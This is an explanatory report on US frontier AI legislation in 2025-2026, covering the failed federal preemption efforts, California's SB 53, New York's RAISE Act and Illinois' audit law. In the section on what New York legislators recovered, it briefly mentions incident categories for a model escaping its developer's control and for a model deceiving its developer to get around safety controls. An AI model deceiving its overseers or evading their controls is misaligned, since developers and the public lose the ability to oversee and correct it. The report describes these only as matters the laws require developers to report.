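In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. Congress was using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures without the usual 60 votes, but the Senate's Byrd Rule excludes provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Ted Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" to remain eligible for further grants from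 BEAD, a federal programme that funds broadband in places with poor internet service.

The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version, but its link to broadband funding created new opponents. The bill contained $500 million for deploying AI, and campaigners warned that states could also lose their share of the broadband programme's full $42 billion, according to Axios. This gave Republican senators with little interest in AI policy a reason to worry about their states' grants.

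The moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Trump's technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, also supported it. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz at a hearing in May that he could hardly imagine how the company would comply with 50 sets of rules. Supporters also warned that differing state laws would help China. But Anthropic, another frontier developer, opposed the moratorium.

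The opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and a former press secretary to Trump, led the Republican governors. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) also describes an appeal from parents whose children had died after being harmed online. One of them, Megan Garcia, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

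Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the loudest Republican critic in the Senate. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act to stop AI tools from copying musicians' voices without consent. At the end of June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt certain laws, including some on child safety and artists' voices. Critics pointed out that states might still be unable to enforce an exempted law if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so Tennessee might lose the protections Blackburn wanted to keep.

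Blackburn abandoned the deal on the night of 30 June. She and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, proposed an amendment to delete the whole provision. The Senate adopted it after 4 a.m. the next day by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against it.

### Why 99 to 1 overstates the opposition

Cruz himself was one of the 99. After the deal collapsed, he withdrew the compromise and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would not have recorded each senator's position. Axios reports that Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Senators who favoured the moratorium could no longer save it, and voting to keep it would only have offended governors and parents' groups.

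The moratorium had come much closer to passing than the vote count suggests. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed it, said that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. If every Democrat voted to delete the moratorium, four Republicans would still have had to join them. Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine sponsored the amendment to delete it, but nobody counted how many other Republicans would have defied their leaders before the deal collapsed.

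Catastrophic risk had little to do with the result. In her speech before the vote, Blackburn praised the states for protecting children and entertainers, and no state had yet enacted a frontier safety law to defend. AI safety groups also campaigned against the moratorium, but there is little sign that they changed Republican senators' minds. Republican governors and attorneys general could do that more easily because they belonged to the same party and were defending their own states' powers. Child-safety groups could point to identifiable victims rather than harm that had not yet occurred. Cruz afterwards blamed China, Newsom and left-wing groups, among others, but did not mention the Republicans who had opposed him.

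The coalition's success still mattered for frontier safety. Three months later California enacted SB 53 without having to risk its broadband grants.

### The defence bill

Trump revived the idea in November 2025, when he called for "one Federal Standard" to replace 50 state regimes. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, pushed to put preemption into the must-pass annual defence policy bill, which sponsors of AI legislation had also hoped to use in 2024. The bill could not pass through reconciliation, so it would need some Democratic votes in the Senate. In early December, Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit", according to Quartz. The ban never reached a vote in either chamber.

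Because there was no vote, it is harder to tell who defeated the ban. Senator Josh Hawley and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, both Republicans, opposed it publicly. More than 290 state legislators wrote to Congress against it, and unions, faith leaders and whistleblowers sent their own letters, according to MacKenzie in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned against the ban. Scalise blamed only the choice of bill and said Republicans would look for another.

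Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that supporters of barring state AI laws lost twice because they offered no meaningful federal standard. That failure helped unite people as different as Steve Bannon, a populist ally of Trump, and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator. The explanation is convincing for 2025 but incomplete, because bills that offered a federal standard also stalled in 2026.

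The article also notes that Trump endorsed preemption shortly after a White House visit by Nathan Leamer, who ran an organisation funded by Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The visit shows that the industry had access to the White House, but Trump's advisers had supported the moratorium since the summer, so he may not have needed persuading.

### Trump's executive order

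Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to BEAD's non-deployment funds, the broadband money left after they had paid for new connections. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, as arguing that a president has no authority to ban state regulation. An executive order directs federal agencies. To override a state law, the government would have to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal statute already overrides it.

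Several states enacted AI laws despite the threat. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days after the order. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that in 2026 Illinois enacted its frontier safety law and California added laws on independent safety assessments and the registration of AI auditors.

In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act of 2024, which dealt with algorithmic bias rather than frontier safety, with a lighter law based on giving people notice. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over the original law, but no court had ruled. The lawsuits probably put pressure on legislators, but they might have rewritten the law anyway because it was already controversial in the state. In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement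 under which existing federal rules could override laws like Colorado's. No court had ruled on the FTC's theory by the end of November.

The administration had its clearest effect on a frontier safety bill in Utah, where it sent a letter rather than suing or cutting funding. Fiefia's HB 286 would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without opposition. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. The letter is good evidence of pressure because it named the bill and went to someone with power over it. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary that June,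 by more than two to one.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan said the cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to take part.

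The draft's main duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers would have to publish safety plans and test results, report serious incidents and hire licensed independent auditors every six months. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, would become a regulator with power to write detailed rules. The developers' duties resembled those in SB 53, but the draft added audits and minimum standards for safety plans.

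In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. They could still regulate how people used AI, and general laws, such as those on privacy and civil rights, would stay in force. The federal audit and transparency duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

How many state laws this would block depended on what counted as regulating development. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would leave state frontier laws in place. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Trahan's office disagreed and named two more California laws the draft would affect, on training data and on watermarks for AI content. Bullock thought the effect would be wider still, because courts often look at what a state law does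 as well as its wording. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because in practice it told slaughterhouses how to operate, which only the federal government could do. Similarly, if a state law required chatbots to be safe for children and companies could comply only by retraining the model, a court might decide that the law regulated development.

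The draft therefore revived the child-safety objection that had helped to defeat the moratorium. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good. His main fear was that it would block stronger state laws that might be passed as the risks grew. He also objected that the audit rules did not clearly require developers to improve safeguards that an auditor had reported as inadequate.

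Other critics objected to the exchange itself. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that companies would use the bar to challenge state laws in court. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen among the draft's critics, and two software and technology associations among its supporters. Leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not be a basis for productive discussion. One safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The White House wanted lighter regulation and had asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

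### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. They put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. State rules protecting minors would remain in force. This was close to what Bullock had called a reasonable compromise, in which Congress would override state rules only where it set equivalent federal ones.

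The bill also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Federal officials could restrict a model on those grounds only in this way, so a developer in Anthropic's position would have the procedure Anthropic lacked in June.

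In September, Cruz and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating an even broader exchange with the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design models to prevent catastrophic risks. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks, such as help with making nuclear or biological weapons, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Negotiators also hoped to let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. Two years earlier, Cruz had tried to stop Congress from giving a voluntary testing institute a permanent basis in law.

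Altman had complained about state rules in 2025, but by September 2026 OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and said it would also support some state legislation. On 14 September Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign new rules, as Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported. By the end of the month the bipartisan Senate talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties had not agreed on a bill and that the committee could not take one up before the November elections.

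### Bargaining after the 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a minimum standard for state laws instead of a maximum, so states could keep laws that protected people better than the federal one. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, she was also considering going ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes.

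A federal minimum that states could exceed would address the main objection to the original draft, but it would remove much of what Republicans and technology companies wanted, because developers would have to follow both the federal rules and any stricter ones in California. Democrats also cannot easily pass the bill alone. They have 56 seats in the new Senate, but ending debate takes 60 votes and overriding a veto by Trump would take 67. The version that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

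At a debate in Washington on 1 December, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year. Fiefia, by then elected to the Utah Senate, planned to reintroduce his bill there in the coming session.

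## The laws that passed in weaker form: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California and New York enacted the first American laws on frontier AI safety while Republicans in Washington were trying to stop states from regulating AI. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and she signed the rewritten version in March 2026. Both laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither includes SB 1047's requirement for independent audits or its ban on releasing dangerous models.

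### Four texts compared

The table compares SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act with the lighter laws that followed them. Its sources are the AGORA database's texts of *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act.

| Measure | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
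|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million, and costly fine-tuned versions | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties only for developers with yearly revenue over $500 million | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for models above 10^26 operations, or for copies distilled from them | Same as SB 53 |
| Duties | Publish and follow a safety protocol; withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk; report incidents in 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety protocol; report incidents in 15 days | Publish and implement a safety protocol; withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk; report incidents in 72 hours | Publish and follow a detailed safety protocol; register with the state; report incidents in 72 hours |
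| Outside checking | Yearly independent audit | No audit; an emergency agency reviews incident reports | No audit; officials can ask to see the full protocol | No audit; a new office oversees developers and writes rules |
| Penalties | Up to 10 or 30 per cent of training compute cost, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
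| Start date | Audits and main penalties in January 2026 | January 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | January 2027 |

Penalties were reduced the most. New York's original maximums of $10 million and $30 million matched what SB 1047 would have allowed for the cheapest newly trained model it covered. But SB 1047's maximums rose with the cost of training, so the developer of a model that cost $1 billion to train could have faced a penalty of $100 million for a first violation. Under either enacted law, the same developer could face at most $1 million for a first violation.

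Although SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, it is easier to enforce in one respect, because California can fine a company for not publishing its safety protocol even when there has been no harm or imminent threat. Cutting back the RAISE Act brought New York no similar benefit, because the original bill already allowed fines without harm.

The earlier texts also let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation. The enacted laws let the attorney general seek only fines, though other state laws may help. The fines apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish basic information about it and report incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to.

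### How SB 53 won Newsom's signature

Wiener built SB 53 around the parts of SB 1047 that Newsom had accepted in his veto message. He kept the published safety protocol, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the plan for a public computing centre. He also kept the compute threshold that Newsom had criticised. He left out the ban on risky releases, the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, damages for harm, checks on data-centre customers and the Board of Frontier Models.

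The bill's opening findings cite the report of the expert group Newsom convened after the veto and repeat much of its case for disclosure. Newsom could therefore sign the bill as the result of a process he had started. According to a floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025), two of the three advocacy groups behind SB 1047, Economic Security California Action and Encode, also sponsored the new bill, along with the Secure AI Project.

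SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from their own internal use of a model. SB 1047 had no such reporting duty, but it would have restricted the internal use.

Wiener made more concessions shortly before the final vote. The amendments cut fines, eliminated audits, relaxed incident reporting and narrowed whistleblower protections, according to a critical investigation of both states' laws (San Francisco Public Press, 2026). SB 1047 would have protected all of a developer's employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger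 has to rely on older California law.

It is not known who asked for each change. Wiener did not answer the newspaper's request for records of his contacts with industry, and legislative officials refused to release them, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence. The Assembly committee's statement that the bill was narrowed to meet opponents' concerns is the best evidence of the reason for these cuts.

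Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, became the only major AI developer to publicly support SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press reports that Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying to influence the bill, though some of that money may have gone toward other legislation. Dayen, the executive editor of the magazine The American Prospect, writes that OpenAI and other large companies also helped weaken SB 53, but he does not identify the clauses.

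Support in the Legislature had hardly changed. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records the Senate's final vote on 13 September as 29 to 8, and the Senate had passed SB 1047 by 30 to 9. Wiener needed lighter duties to win over Newsom, or to reduce the number of companies asking Newsom for another veto, rather than to win a majority. The concessions worked, and Newsom signed the bill. His signing statement called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and the following January he boasted that New York had "adopted our approach".

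### The RAISE Act before Hochul's changes

Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, had written a stricter bill. An early version on the New York State Senate's website required annual independent audits and protected employees who warned of a critical harm. It also held a developer responsible if its activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for someone else to cause the harm. The legislators removed the audits and employee protections and narrowed that responsibility before the bill passed in June 2025. California's SB 53 also lost its audit requirement before it reached Newsom.

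The bill that passed still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban also covered a company's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and testing. Developers had to report incidents that showed an increased risk, including theft of a model's weights, even if nobody had been hurt.

The bill also covered distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The sponsors wanted the law to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek, which reportedly used the technique.

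New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act on 12 June by a near-unanimous vote, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Legislators received 79 letters about the bill, 73 of them in favour. The free-market Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have too much freedom to decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk". The bill did leave that phrase undefined, so a developer with a borderline test result could not have known in advance whether it was allowed to release the model.

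### How New York rewrites a bill after passing it

New York's governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, or 30 days if the Legislature is out of session. That period starts only when the bill is formally delivered, and *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, noted that delivery might not happen for six months. Governor Hochul therefore had the rest of the year to decide, and both sides could lobby her while she did.

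On 9 December Hochul sent legislators a redline, a copy of the bill marked with the changes she wanted. Dayen explains that New York governors use redlines almost like a line-item veto, although legislators have to agree to the edits. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul had crossed out the entire text and replaced it with the wording of SB 53, almost unchanged. The redline set a 15-day deadline for incident reports, capped fines at $1 million and removed the ban on risky releases. "The message has been very clear: Take it or leave it," one of Lapowsky's sources said.

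The two sides had ten days to negotiate. Legislators at first would not accept such a large cut, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), but the two sides reached a deal and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the memo she attached, which made her signature conditional on later changes. Such changes are called chapter amendments because each new law in New York becomes a numbered chapter, which a second bill can then amend.

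So the text Hochul signed in December still contained the ban and fines of up to $30 million. The sponsors' press release that day, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), instead listed terms from the agreed rewrite, such as a $3 million fine for repeat violations. It did not mention that legislators had yet to pass the rewrite.

The sponsors introduced the amending bill on 6 January 2026. Both houses had passed it by 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It repealed and replaced the original text. The original law was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after Hochul signed it, so the stricter version was apparently in force for eight days.

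Newsom could only sign or veto SB 1047, but Hochul could keep a bill's name and replace its contents, which gave her much more control over the result. The procedure also let the sponsors bargain with the governor after the Legislature had gone home, a chance Wiener did not have in 2024. Without this procedure, Hochul might have vetoed the RAISE Act.

### What the legislators recovered

The RAISE Act's final text still comes mostly from SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that the provisions New York borrowed are about a 95 per cent match with the California law. But the sponsors won several changes to Governor Hochul's December proposal.

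The final RAISE Act restored the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which starts when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. Repeat violations carry a fine of up to $3 million. A developer's safety protocol must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each risk, while California's SB 53 requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. A regulator could use New York's stricter wording to reject a vague plan.

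The most valuable gain in the RAISE Act is probably a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banking and insurance. The office can write rules, ask for further reports and charge the largest developers for its costs. Those developers must file a statement with the office every two years, naming their main owners, and may not operate a frontier model in New York without one. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day. California legislators removed a similar fee-funded body, the Frontier Model Division, from SB 1047 in August 2024. Under SB 53, no agency can write general safety rules, and California's technology department can only recommend changes to the law's definitions of who it covers.

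The 72-hour deadline applies to fewer incidents than it did in the original RAISE Act, because New York also adopted California's narrower definition of an incident. Suppose a hacker steals a model's weights. Under the original act, the developer would have had to tell the state within three days if the theft clearly increased the risk of a critical harm. Under the amended act, the theft counts as an incident only once it has led to death or injury. The same is true of a model that escapes its developer's control. One category doesn't require death or injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

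Gounardes had worded the rule on stolen weights to avoid this weakness in California's law. But the governor's office insisted on California's approach, and he accepted the change in December. "We could not get them to see our point of view on that," he told the San Francisco Public Press.

The sponsors also failed to keep the test based on spending, so a start-up that has raised billions but sells very little can train a frontier model without meeting the revenue threshold. They lost the clause on distillation too. The law became stricter in one way, because a catastrophe now means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of 100 or more.

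### Lobbying and fundraisers

Opponents spent heavily while the bill waited. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York during 2025, according to Lapowsky. It paid for online advertisements and text messages warning that the act would destroy jobs. In the week of the redline, a super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, released its first advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. One person who had seen the redline told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," but admitted that this was a guess about Hochul's motive.

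Both sides raised money for Hochul's 2026 re-election campaign. Bores co-hosted an event in Manhattan on 3 October that brought in nearly $250,000. Dayen reports, without giving amounts, that the trade group Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, an investor whom several accounts connect with the campaign against SB 1047, also held fundraisers. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had delayed acting on the bill for months to collect as much as she could from both sides. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations "have no impact on government decisions".

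The redline is better evidence of industry influence than the donations. Tech:NYC had said it wanted the RAISE Act to be more like California's law, and Hochul then proposed California's law. But she copied a public statute that another Democratic governor had already signed, and she could have chosen it without any lobbying, to keep the two states' laws consistent. Lapowsky's sources also said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's and that Hochul's proposal ignored those preferences, so she was not simply passing on a draft from the bill's opponents.

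Gounardes said he "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations over the text. How much the lobbying changed Hochul's position is unknown, because no record of her view before it began has come to light.

### Failure or first step

Both laws improve on the voluntary promises that came before them. A company now risks a fine if it releases a model before the safeguards required by its own safety protocol are ready. The laws also forbid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Bores called SB 53 "merely a first step", and according to the law's own findings, California may need further legislation as smaller companies' models become more dangerous.

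The promise is enforceable, but the company can rewrite it. A developer that weakens its protocol has up to 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. A company could also decide that an early release is worth a $1 million fine. The original RAISE Act would have let the attorney general ask a court to block the release.

Critics judge the laws against what legislators had first proposed. The San Francisco Public Press writes that the late amendments turned SB 53 from an early warning system into "an exercise in post-disaster documentation". One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between Hochul's December proposal and a veto, because California's law already bound the same companies. That was a fair description of the proposal, but less so of the final law, which has its own office and rule-making power.

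The ban on risky releases was the most important loss, but it was reasonable to argue for dropping it because reliable tests were lacking, which had already been a strong objection to SB 1047. The narrower incident reports are harder to defend. A company can detect the theft of its model weights without settled science, and prompt reports of such events would have supplied some of the evidence that Newsom found missing in 2024. A broad duty might have sent officials more trivial reports than they could handle, but the original RAISE Act guarded against that by requiring "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk.

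### Illinois restores the audit

Lapowsky's sources had feared that SB 53, intended as a minimum, would become the most that any state could demand. Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as the first state law of its kind.

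In most other respects, the Illinois law follows those of California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same core template, with stronger rules on internal whistleblowing and a bar on local AI regulation. The maximum fines are the same as New York's. Dougherty (2026) reported from the signing that legislators estimated the three states together make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, and blamed "special interests" for their failure to do so.

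Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. SB 1047 would have required audits two years earlier and covered a longer list of duties. Auditors in Illinois will mostly check whether a company followed its own plan. Even so, Illinois enacted an audit requirement within a year of legislators in California and New York dropping theirs in 2025. In 2026 California also passed the laws on independent safety assessments and the registration of AI auditors that LaCasse reported.

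### Where the laws stood in December 2026

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. The first summary will give the public its first official count of these incidents.

The amended RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the Illinois law. Its new office, DIGIT, had announced its first full-time employee only in September. By late November, the office had opened a portal where the largest developers must register, and Attorney General Letitia James had created a unit to enforce the act, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

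New York was also adding some outside checking that the act does not require. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety protocols. The centre could show whether a protocol is any good, which a compliance audit might not. But the act gives it no right to examine a model that a developer refuses to share.

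In September, Hochul said the state could go further and require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. DIGIT's power to make rules covers the act's existing duties and additional reporting, so a compulsory kill switch would probably need a new law.

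## The argument from innovation and the race with China

In California, Washington, London and Brussels, opponents of frontier AI rules argued that strict rules would hold back developers at home and help a rival elsewhere. The argument has four premises:

1. The rule imposes real costs on developers.
2. Those costs slow the leading developers or drive them away.
3. A rival place gains as a result.
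4. That loss does more harm than the rule would prevent.

The conclusion needs all four. A rule could be expensive, for instance, without helping a rival whose companies had to follow it too.

### A different rival in each place

| Where | Main rival | Feared loss | Would the rule bind the rival's developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Other US states | Companies, jobs and tax revenue | Yes, if they did business in California |
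| European Union | United States | A European AI industry | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Britain | United States | Investment by American companies | Unknown, because ministers published no bill |
| Washington | China | Economic and military leadership | Only for models offered in the United States |

SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) warned Newsom that innovators would consider doing business elsewhere and that users would turn to less safe foreign models. In Europe, Mistral argued that strict rules would entrench American companies. British ministers hesitated to discourage investment, particularly by American firms, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*.

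Evidence that regulation would drive companies out of California does not necessarily support the claim that it would help China. A start-up can move from San Francisco to Texas fairly easily, but OpenAI is not going to move to Beijing, so the argument about China depends on rules slowing American developers.

### Draghi on European competitiveness

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, published his report on European competitiveness in September 2024, at the Commission's request. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks. *Draghi's European Competitiveness Report* (Kirkwood, 2024) notes that Draghi used the AI Act's compute threshold as an example of excessive precaution, since some of the best models already exceeded it. He also criticised unclear overlaps between the Act and EU privacy law,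 according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) quoted him as saying of the two laws, "we are killing our companies".

But Draghi also blamed Europe's divided markets, shortage of venture capital and poorly focused research spending. Kirkwood contrasts his work with that of the law professor Anu Bradford, who thinks weak capital markets and an incomplete single market explain most of the lag. She argues that a common privacy law probably helps innovation, because 27 national laws would be harder to follow. American companies make the same point when they ask Congress for a single AI law.

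A year later, Draghi asked the EU to pause part of the Act. *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* (Kroet and Genovese, 2025) reports that he wanted to delay only the coming rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in health care and infrastructure. He said the first rules had "landed without major complications" and that the code of practice had clarified developers' responsibilities. The best-known critic of Europe's regulatory burden was therefore not asking for relief for frontier developers.

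### DeepSeek and Vance's speech

DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 competed well with the leading American models, reportedly at a fraction of their cost, and anyone could download it. A week later American shares lost about $1 trillion in value, according to *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), testimony to Congress by a researcher at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

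Politicians disagreed about how to respond to DeepSeek's AI model. Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) lists tighter export controls, more research money and lighter regulation among the proposals. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, wanted to keep China from getting the most advanced American models. Ted Cruz said that Biden's AI policies had "impeded" American leadership. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said Biden had "hamstrung" American companies with his executive order without asking whether China would do the same.

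The dates do not support Cruz and Sacks's argument very well. When DeepSeek released R1, no American statute imposed safety duties on frontier developers. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and Biden's order had required companies to report their tests but not to get permission before releasing a model. China had narrowed the gap while American developers faced very little safety regulation. R1 did not cause the order's repeal either, since Trump revoked it on the day of the release and his party had promised to do so six months earlier.

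The American technology industry still used R1 to lobby the administration for more favourable policies, Alper and Godoy reported for Reuters. In April, Thierer told a House subcommittee chaired by Jay Obernolte that overriding or suspending state AI proposals was one of eight steps America needed to take to beat China. In May, executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and two other companies asked Cruz's committee for minimal regulation and maximum government support, according to Axios (2025). Two years earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked Congress to regulate AI.

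Between R1's release and that hearing, Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known speech on this side of the debate, at the Paris summit on 11 February. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He attributed America's lead to its open regulatory environment and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off (R Street Institute, *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*). He also told foreign governments not to tighten their rules on American technology companies. He did not name China, though he warned his audience against partnerships with authoritarian regimes (Vance 2025, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*).

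Vance also argued that established companies often ask for safety rules because the rules protect them from competitors. This suspicion is reasonable in general but fits the frontier bills poorly. Google, Meta and OpenAI objected to SB 1047, which would have put its main duties on developers like them. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits Vance's argument better, but no other major developer supported that bill.

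### The claim about state laws

Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee quoted Vance's speech in a fact sheet defending the moratorium on state AI laws. Its *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* warned that America risked losing its dominance to China unless Congress acted, but did not estimate how much any state law had slowed a developer.

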